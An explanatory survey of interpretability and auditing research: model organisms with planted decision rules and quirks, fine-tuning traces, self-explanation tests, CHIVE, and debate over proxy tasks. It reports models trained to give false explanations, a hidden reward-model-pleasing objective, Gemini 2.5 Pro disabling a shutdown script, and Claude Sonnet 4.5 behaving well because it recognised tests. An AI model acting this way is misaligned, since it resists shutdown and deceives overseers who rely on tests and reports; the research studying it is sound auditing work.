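To control what a model reveals, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to answer yes-or-no questions about whether to buy a car, whether to choose a film or whether a request violates a policy. Each input has ten named fields. Five have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as the price. The answer depends on a randomly chosen decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. The researchers kept only models that followed their decision tree more than 95% of the time.

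One of the simplest models recommends a car if its condition is "used". One of its test inputs was a used white BMW from 2016 with a cloth interior, priced at $37,259, and it answered yes. What such a model says about its reasons depends on its training:

| Training | How the model continues after "yes, because" |
|---|---|
| Answers with truthful explanations | The condition is "used" |
| Answers with false explanations | A field that the rule ignores, such as the colour |
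| Answers only | Usually nothing, or something unrelated |

A tree with more fields can be much harder to work out. Suppose a model outputs yes for used cars with leather interiors and new cars with cloth interiors, and no for the rest. Neither condition nor interior predicts the answer alone, so an investigator has to consider them together.

But many of the rules are simpler than their number of fields suggests. A two-field tree has four end points, each covering about a quarter of the cars. Zhong and colleagues required between 40% and 60% of the answers to be yes, so two of the four end points must be yes. If the first field separates new cars from used ones, and both yes end points are for used cars, the second field makes no difference. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) checked 80 of the car models and found that a single field was enough to reproduce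 10 of the 20 two-field rules and 2 of the 20 three-field rules.

### What the tools added

For each model, the investigator sees ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool. GPT-5.1 writes down what it thinks the rule is, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other inputs. The score is how often its answers match the model's:

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
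|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the only internal tools that clearly helped were the gradient and RelP, a modified gradient that uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. The other internal tools gave results close to those with no tool. The margins of error are about two points.

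Even truthful explanations raised the accuracy only to 81.8%. Each explanation covers only one input's path through the tree, and the investigator was given only the first ten tokens of each explanation, which is probably too short for a rule with three or four fields. False explanations lowered the accuracy by only about two points, since the investigator could compare them with the ten answers.

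Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that samples 200,000 decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and classifies each new input by a vote among the rest. It uses no information from inside the model, but it correctly assumes that the rule is a tree. Its accuracy was 77.1% with no explanation, almost the same as the gradient, and 78.5% with false explanations, almost the same as RelP. Some of the gap between RelP and no tool may therefore arise because GPT-5.1 used the ten examples poorly.

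RelP has a clearer advantage in finding which fields matter. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which is high only if an investigator names most of the right fields and few wrong ones. With no explanation, F1 was 78.4% with RelP, 68.0% with the tree program and 61.6% with no tool. Predicting the answers is harder because the investigator also needs the thresholds for numbers such as the price. With four-field rules, accuracy was between 57% and 61% regardless of the tool.

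Unlike a real auditor, the investigator could not choose its ten inputs. If a rule depended on only one field, an auditor could find that field by starting with one car and changing one field at a time, moving numbers to the opposite end of their range. Ten cars would be enough, the original and nine altered ones, because if none of the nine changes the answer, the tenth field must be the deciding one. Zhong and colleagues list the fixed inputs as a limitation. The gains from RelP and the gradient might shrink if the investigator could experiment like this.

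### Reading the topic or reading the decision

To find out why most internal tools failed to help, Zhong and colleagues took the scores that each tool gave to the five two-valued car fields in 80 models. They calculated how much of the variation in these scores three factors could explain: which field it was, what value it had, and whether it was in the model's rule.

The following made-up scores for two tools show why this is informative. Each cell gives the score for condition, then the score for colour:

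| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Model whose rule uses condition | 9, 3 | 9, 3 |
| Model whose rule uses colour | 9, 3 | 3, 9 |

On the first model, both tools seem to have found the rule. But Tool A gives condition a high score in both models, so all of its variation depends on which field it is scoring. Tool B's scores depend entirely on whether the field is in the rule. Only Tool B would help an investigator. These are the results for some of the real tools:

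| Tool | Variation due to the field | Added by its value | Added by being in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, favouring rare features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder variant that favours rare features mostly picked up the topic, meaning the fields that the text mentions. For the used BMW, this autoencoder listed features for the BMW brand, car models and descriptions of condition. The condition features are relevant, but the list doesn't distinguish them from the others, because they are active whenever a text describes an object's condition, whether or not the decision depends on it. Ranking the features by gradient removed the preference for particular fields but didn't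 reveal which fields were in the rule.

RelP's scores for the same car were 7.85 for condition and 6.82 for the price, which doesn't affect the decision. RelP usually gives the price a high score. The price averaged 7.3 in models that ignored it, compared with 2.5 for condition in models that ignored condition. The table doesn't show this problem because it leaves out the five numeric fields. An investigator with only one model can't know these usual scores and may mistake the price for part of the rule.

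### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Pando's rules, like most planted behaviours, come from fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on an existing model. When the fine-tuning data are all about one subject, the training may leave traces in the model that natural behaviours do not.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found such marks, as the title of their paper, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, suggests. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

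δ = average of (fine-tuned model's activation − original model's activation)

The researchers used Patchscopes to translate δ into words. They also added δ to the fine-tuned model's activations and examined the text it generated. One model had acquired a preference for cats after being fine-tuned only on lists of numbers. When the researchers added δ and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cats.

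The test covered 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent running on GPT-5 received the information extracted from δ and could send five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned versions of each model. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, and for 82% without any prompts. An agent without δ identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

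The agent may have recognised the training data without learning anything about how the behaviour works, though its results are impressive for a tool that examines a model's internals. The trace appeared from the first few tokens of web texts that gave the models no reason to show their planted behaviour. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing "cakes" all the time. Consistent with this, removing the direction δ made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and made two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training, such as turning a raw language model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace.

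Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. When ordinary text made up half the data, agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But some models, especially a small Llama model, then learned less of what they were supposed to. A weaker trace may therefore come with a weaker behaviour, so a fair comparison has to hold the strength of the behaviour constant.

### The same quirk, trained in different ways

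In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, bringing up Italian food whenever the subject is food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk would show it about equally often.

Seven methods were used to train the hidden behaviours, or quirks, into the models. Three fine-tune a finished model, one on example conversations, one on documents and one on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Another three do the same with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, integrated DPO, puts the quirk into the preference data that the model's original developers used and repeats that stage of training. It comes closest to how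 a model might pick up a quirk by accident.

They also trained 96 student models. Each starts as a clean model and learns from the answers of a teacher that has the quirk. Teacher and student come from different model families, OLMo and Gemma, because a student can pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data if the two models share an origin.

The researchers then tested whether an investigator could identify the quirk from what an activation oracle wrote about the model's activations on unrelated prompts:

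| Models | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Students, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

A researcher who tested the oracle on only one of these groups could conclude that it works fairly well or hardly at all, depending on the group. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a teacher model's answers look more natural than typical fine-tuning data, so student models don't pick up the odd style that makes other models easy to interpret.

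No simple rule predicts which training methods make a quirk easy to find. The ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the model family, although quirks trained with integrated DPO were usually among the hardest to find. Shuffling the training examples made little difference, but the researchers could only test this for the cake quirk.

Mixing in unrelated data had inconsistent effects. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about equally hard in four. Minder and colleagues, however, found a consistent reduction. Only Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the quirk equally strong, so the reduction in the earlier study may have come partly from weakening the behaviour. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies also used different data and different methods of reading the activations.

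All of these models have about a billion parameters, and Szablewski and colleagues think they are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour such as deception. The gap between trained models and students may be a different size in large models. But the study shows that two models can display the same quirk equally often and still differ greatly in how easy it is to find by examining their internals.

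### Finding symptoms without the cause

Another approach is to train a model to report on itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained a single set of additional weights that makes each model describe its own behaviour. They added these weights to the AuditBench models, which had not been part of this training. The investigating agent succeeded 59% of the time with the weights, 53% with the next-best tool in their comparison, and 44% with the best tool that reads or changes activations. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for the plain-text tool, so the lead over prompting may be small.

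Shenoy and colleagues also tried their method on a public replica of the model from the 2025 auditing game, which has 52 known habits, all of which serve to please a reward model. With the method's additional weights, the model admitted to 16 of these habits in its answers to 100 general questions, compared with two without them. But it never said that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model, the objective that the human teams had been looking for. The method would therefore succeed in an auditing game that gave credit for finding any one habit, even though it missed this objective.

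### Does failure in an easy setting predict failure in a hard one?

When a tool beats an investigator who has the same examples and the same opportunities to question the model, we can reasonably conclude that the tool helps with models trained in that way. Expecting similar help with a naturally trained model means assuming that both kinds of model store their behaviour in similar ways. The student models show that this assumption is risky, because it failed even between models with the same quirk.

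A method can fail for many reasons, and one poor result is not enough to dismiss it, as the rebuilt honesty-steering tool showed. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless argue that methods that struggle in Pando are unlikely to succeed in real audits, so Pando gives a lower bound on the difficulty of those audits. Pando is easier because its rules are short, every field has a name, and each answer is yes or no. Real audits offer none of these advantages.

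This argument works only if Pando is easier in every way that matters to the tool, and for sparse autoencoders it isn't. They failed on Pando, which was supposed to be the easier test, but helped on AuditBench, which is more realistic. One AuditBench model expresses scepticism about laws to regulate AI. On the version that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. An activation oracle (14 of 16) and a prompting tool (15 of 16) helped more. The sparse autoencoder helped because features for AI governance and for criticism of government systems showed the agent what to ask about, and finding the topic was the main difficulty. In Pando, the topic is already known, so a tool that reveals only the topic can't help.

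Success in Pando also doesn't show that a method can find an unknown behaviour. RelP and the gradient did best in Pando, where the investigator knows which answer to explain and which fields might have caused it. Someone looking for an unknown behaviour has no list of possible causes and may not know which answers are suspicious.

Pando may also be unusually hard for some tools. Its sparse autoencoders were trained on the original Gemma, before fine-tuning gave the model a rule about used cars. Zhong and colleagues tried mixing general text into the fine-tuning, partly to keep the model's activations closer to those the autoencoders were trained on, but this did not help the autoencoders or the logit lens. Even so, a habit that a model acquires during its main training might have its own features, which an autoencoder trained on that model could pick up.

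Fine-tuning also damaged Pando's models. Wang and colleagues found that the models scored only 86% as high as the original model on the quality of ordinary conversation. They retrained 80 of the models with DPO, keeping the same rules and standard of accuracy, and this repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This correlation doesn't prove that the damage had hidden the rules, but it does mean that a failure on the released models may be partly due to how Zhong and colleagues trained them.

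If a tool can't tell which of ten named fields decides a yes-or-no answer, nobody should rely on it to identify the cause of a subtler decision without new evidence that it can. This limits the use of sparse autoencoders and the logit lens for explaining decisions, though both may still be useful for suggesting topics to investigate. As Karvonen and colleagues note, it is unclear whether any tool's success with planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally, and planting more behaviours cannot settle the question.

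## Testing whether an explanation predicts what the model will do

When a behaviour arises naturally, nobody knows its cause in advance, but an explanation of it usually leads to predictions that a researcher can check. Suppose a language model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" The researcher can ask the model that question and check the prediction against its actual answer, without needing a theory of what happens inside the network.

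*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. Earlier tests often asked observers to predict the answer to the original question, but the explanation may reveal that answer.

### Asking the model a related question

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers, and on choosing the better of two replies to a post. For the yes-or-no questions, the test has three steps:

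1. A language model reads the explanation and writes ten related questions.
2. People decide which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. They may use common sense to fill gaps. Questions with no implied answer drop out.
3. The model answers the remaining questions.

The main score is

precision = remaining questions that the model answers as people expected / all remaining questions

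In one case, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. The explanation is coherent, and readers would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but it said the opposite.

An explanation could get high precision by implying answers only to near copies of the original question. A second score therefore measures variety:

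generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining questions

One measure of similarity divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring words such as "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six distinct words. If only these two questions remained, the generality would be 0.5.

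Precision on the yes-or-no questions was about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer. It did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make them more predictive. To check that the score can detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

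But they did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation. Someone who ignores the claim that all birds can fly, and expects a capable model to answer correctly, will predict "no" for penguins and probably be right. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adds this comparison by having both people and language models predict the answers before and after seeing the explanation.

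The result also depends on the observer. On the yes-or-no questions, agreement between people was 0.504, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well (0.486). When the task was to choose between two replies, agreement between people was only 0.265, so it was often unclear what the explanation implied.

Even a perfect score would not show that an explanation describes the mechanism. Alice's and Bob's explanations of the small XOR network both predict every answer, but they describe different steps.

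### Attributions turned into predictors

An attribution is a list of numbers, so researchers can replace the human observer with a fixed calculation. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called AXE in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. For each input, AXE takes the features the attribution ranks highest and finds the examples in the dataset most similar to the input on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output for the input from the model's outputs for these neighbours. The attribution's score is how often these predictions are right. AXE uses only real examples, so it avoids the damaged inputs that the deletion test relies on.

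AXE was tested on ten models designed to mislead attribution methods. Each model bases its decision on race or gender when the input describes a real person, but switches to a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The attribution method then reports the harmless feature. For all ten models, AXE gave the highest score to explanations that named race or gender. A score based on how much the output changes when the most important feature is altered failed on three of the ten, and one based on altering unimportant features failed on seven.

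Selbæk and Hammer (2026) use the whole explanation, instead of its top features, to predict the model's output in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. One method they test, the partial dependence plot, draws a curve for each feature that shows what the model's average output would be if every example had a given value of that feature. To predict the output for a new input, they read one value from each curve and add them up. The score is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that these sums reproduce.

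Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin, and let the model compute

f = x₁ + x₁x₂

The curve for x₁ is x₁ itself and the curve for x₂ is flat, because x₁x₂ averages to zero. The prediction is therefore x₁, which gives an R² of 0.5. The other half of the variation comes from the interaction between the features, which no sum of separate curves could capture. Selbæk and Hammer prove that adding partial dependence curves gives the best possible sum whenever the features are independent.

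Suppose someone damages the explanation by swapping the two values on the x₁ curve. The prediction becomes −x₁ and R² drops to −1.5, much worse than always predicting the average. Selbæk and Hammer damaged real explanations by shuffling the values along each curve. On 13 datasets, the average R² fell from 0.798 to −0.416 for SHAP and from 0.702 to −0.654 for partial dependence.

They then checked how often other metrics preferred the intact explanation to the shuffled one:

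| Metric | What it rewards | Preferred the intact explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Scores that match the effect of replacing groups of features | 99.8% |
| R² of the predictor | Accurate predictions of the model's output | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | Explanations that barely change when the input barely changes | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | Scores that match the effect of small random changes | 34.7% |
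| Sparseness | Credit concentrated on a few features | 29.1% |
| Complexity | Credit concentrated on a few features | 28.3% |

Infidelity, unlike sparseness and complexity, is meant to measure faithfulness, yet it usually gave the shuffled version a better score. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the new score did no better than the best existing metric.

A predictor can also get a high R² with little help from the explanation. One control used curves drawn directly from the model's predictions, without any attribution method, and rescaled to fit. These curves had an average R² of 0.781, compared with 0.823 for rescaled SHAP curves. A predictor that averaged the total SHAP scores of nearby examples would ignore the individual attributions entirely. The scores for each example always add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, so the prediction would be the same however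 SHAP divided that total among the features.

When features are correlated, a wrong explanation can get a perfect score from both AXE and the added curves. The earlier model computes f = x₁ and ignores x₂, which is a copy of x₁. An explanation that gives all the credit to x₂ gets a perfect score from AXE, because the nearest neighbours are the same for both features. An explanation that splits the credit equally gets an R² of 1 when its curves are added, because half of x₁ plus half of x₂ equals x₁. To find out which feature the model uses, a researcher has to change one and leave the other alone.

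### CHIVE and the misread function

Karvonen and colleagues make such changes to prompts in *Would This Change Your Answer?* Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour that nobody planted. It gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviours and investigates each one with about 10 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks every response for the behaviour using the same yes-or-no question. A judge then rates how well the experiments support the explanation.

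One prompt was a request to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When Opus renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The calculation was the same, so the original names must have caused the error.

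Opus also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues do not treat it as ground truth, because it may be partly wrong. Their test uses only the measured results. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out anything in between, since 30 responses give only a rough estimate of a rate. For randomNum, the rule works like this:

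| Edit | Responses with the error | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% | True |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% | True |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% | True |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% | Left out |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs in the function | 43% | Left out |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | False |

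The false claims are plausible. Opus had picked each of these edits as worth trying, and many readers would expect the comment to fix the error.

Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. Language-model judges then remove claims with a vague mechanism, claims whose result does not recur in a second experiment, and edits that change several things at once. For Gemma, filtering the claims and equalising the number of true and false ones reduced the set from 4,433 to 1,294. The filters favour behaviours with a clear cause, but the main result was the same on the full set.

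### No improvement from three tools

The test resembles an auditing game. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and a claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the transcript-only baseline, it sees nothing else. In the other conditions, it can also call an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. All three tools had helped investigators find planted behaviours.

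The score is the AUROC, here the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors:

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
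| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same when the researchers explained the behaviour of Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma-3-27B, allowed more tool calls, or had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings.

The baseline left room for improvement. In a version of the test where Qwen reasoned before answering, the researchers selected the claims the baseline was unsure about. The baseline's AUROC on these claims was 0.78, and the tools still did not help.

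The predictor did make some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma misread a piece of computer-generated code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated that phrase and did not mention where the code came from. Opus correctly concluded that Gemma was repeating a memorised association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding code.

In another case, Gemma had to look up Twitch streamers' goals and chose the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, Opus had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

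The tools tended to make Opus less likely to predict that an edit would matter. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

### Why reading activations may not reveal a cause

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 true claims and found that the autoencoder's text stated the cause for only three, or 0.6%. The share was still only 1.2% when they looked at every token in the conversation instead of just those Opus had chosen. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could work out from the transcript.

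Planted behaviours are easier for these tools because narrow fine-tuning often leaves a concept active even when it is unrelated to the conversation, as in the model trained to prefer cats. In the randomNum example, the cause is two words in the prompt, and any description of the prompt is likely to mention them whether or not they matter.

Karvonen and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the failure, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would need to analyse weights or circuits. The information may be there, but current tools may be unable to extract it. Or the predictor may need a better way of using the tools.

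It also excluded activation patching and steering, the methods best suited to questions about causes, so its result does not apply to them. Predictors could read the model's activations but not change them, because patching an activation comes close to running the experiment whose outcome they were supposed to predict. The best achievable score is unknown, since some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

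A model can also be trained to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the results of CHIVE experiments, and each became about as good as Opus at predicting how edits would change its own behaviour. But when a Qwen model and a Llama model of about the same size were trained on the same data about one of them, both predicted that model's behaviour equally well. The skill therefore probably came from the training examples, not from any special access a model has to itself.

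They also trained models to explain their behaviour in writing. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. The same explanation can therefore pass or fail a test of counterfactual simulatability depending on the predictor.

### Are the checkable questions like the uncheckable ones?

Nobody needs a tool to find out whether renaming two parameters will fix an error, because it is easy to rename them. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and defend their test as a proxy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

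1. Interpretability tools are most valuable where no other method can check the answer, for example when a model may suspect that it is being tested but does not say so.
2. In such cases, nobody can measure how often the tools are right.
3. Other questions have the same shape (a model did something unusual, and someone wants to know why) and do have answers that researchers can check.
4. A tool that does better on these questions is probably more reliable on the others too, and failure on them is a bad sign.

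The third premise is the weakest, as the first two are hard to dispute. Karvonen and colleagues concede that the proxy is good only to the extent that prompt edits can reveal the causes people use the tools to find. They are somewhat optimistic because many of their edits change how the model interprets its prompt, such as how it reads an ambiguous sentence.

But a question about hidden suspicion can be about whether the model represents the situation as a test, or about whether that representation changed its behaviour. Only the second is a question about causes, like the claims in CHIVE. A tool could be poor at identifying causes and still good at detecting that a concept is present, as the tools in CHIVE seemed to be. The negative result is therefore a reason to doubt statements such as "the model behaved well because it suspected a test", but it gives much less reason to doubt that the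 suspicion was there.

A method that succeeds on CHIVE may still fail when the cause of a model's behavior is a suspicion. In CHIVE, the cause is always something in the prompt that an editor can remove, and the model has no reason to hide it. A suspicion may depend on many small clues at once, and a future model might have learned to disguise it.

Defenders of these tools can reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then check in other ways. The best-known example is the discovery of mistranslated training data behind Claude's unexpected Russian answers. Karvonen and colleagues described that behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five hypotheses. Opus 4.1 listed the right cause among its first three in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. For three other published examples, the right cause was among the first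 three at least eight times out of ten. The models may have had an advantage, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. Still, the tool's suggestions were less surprising than they had seemed, and it was harder to work out which hypothesis was right.

### Judging methods by what they achieve

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in 2025 by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes a broader case for proxy tasks. Their team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now recommend that researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then find a task on current models that measures progress towards it. One of their examples is predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. A task is good enough if success on it would convince the researcher that they had made progress.

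Their main evidence is their own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They spent much of 2024 on this research and for a long time measured progress by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. The error went down, but they could not say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be. They learned more from practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. SAEs helped them discover unexpected things inside models, but not enough to justify the effort, and the team made them a lower priority.

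They also recommend trying simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. The team predicted that a clearer prompt would stop the behaviour, and they could test this without access to the model's internals. When they told Gemini that shutting down took priority over the maths problems, it always complied.

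*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the approach but warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting its goal once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind had raised the same problem with the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such models but miss strategic deception. The team proposes to keep looking for ways that success on the task could stop reflecting progress toward the goal, and to replace the task when that happens. This relies on the researcher's judgement, since nobody can measure how well the task represents a goal that concerns future models.

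*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the approach "quietly broken". A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another reader replies that most progress comes in small steps. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. They suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, such as two weeks, and then looking for a task that could prove the resulting idea wrong.

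Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, takes a position in between: according to Google DeepMind, he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research. An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why. The model had behaved perfectly in Anthropic's existing safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. If the team had searched for the direction that produced the most misbehaviour, they could have found one that caused misbehaviour without making the model less suspicious. They had to choose the direction for its effect on the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and use the rate of misbehaviour only as an independent check. The direction might still contain something related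 to misbehaviour, though Nanda and colleagues think this unlikely.

The Sonnet experiment tested cause directly by intervening on the model, which CHIVE does not allow. It is some of the best evidence that work on a model's internals can be useful even when nobody fully understands the model. But it does not show that a tool's description of those internals is true, because a direction can change a model's behaviour without being what normally produces it.

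### Tools in use before anyone has validated them

AI companies already use interpretability tools, although these questions remain unsettled. Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic used them in its published assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicions of being tested, thoughts about how a grader would score an answer, and negative emotions that the model did not express. Nobody knows whether the model really had these thoughts or emotions, and Anthropic presented most of its examples with warnings about how far to trust them.

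Google DeepMind also lists monitoring as a use of a model's internals, and describes monitors built on probes (simple classifiers that read activations) as cheap and effective. A monitor can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as it raises an alarm more often when there is a problem than when there isn't. Staff can follow up an alarm by reading the conversation, changing the prompt or searching the training data, but they have nothing to follow up when the monitor raises no alarm. To find out how often it misses a real problem, they would need another way to identify cases in which a model had a dangerous thought and did not express it.
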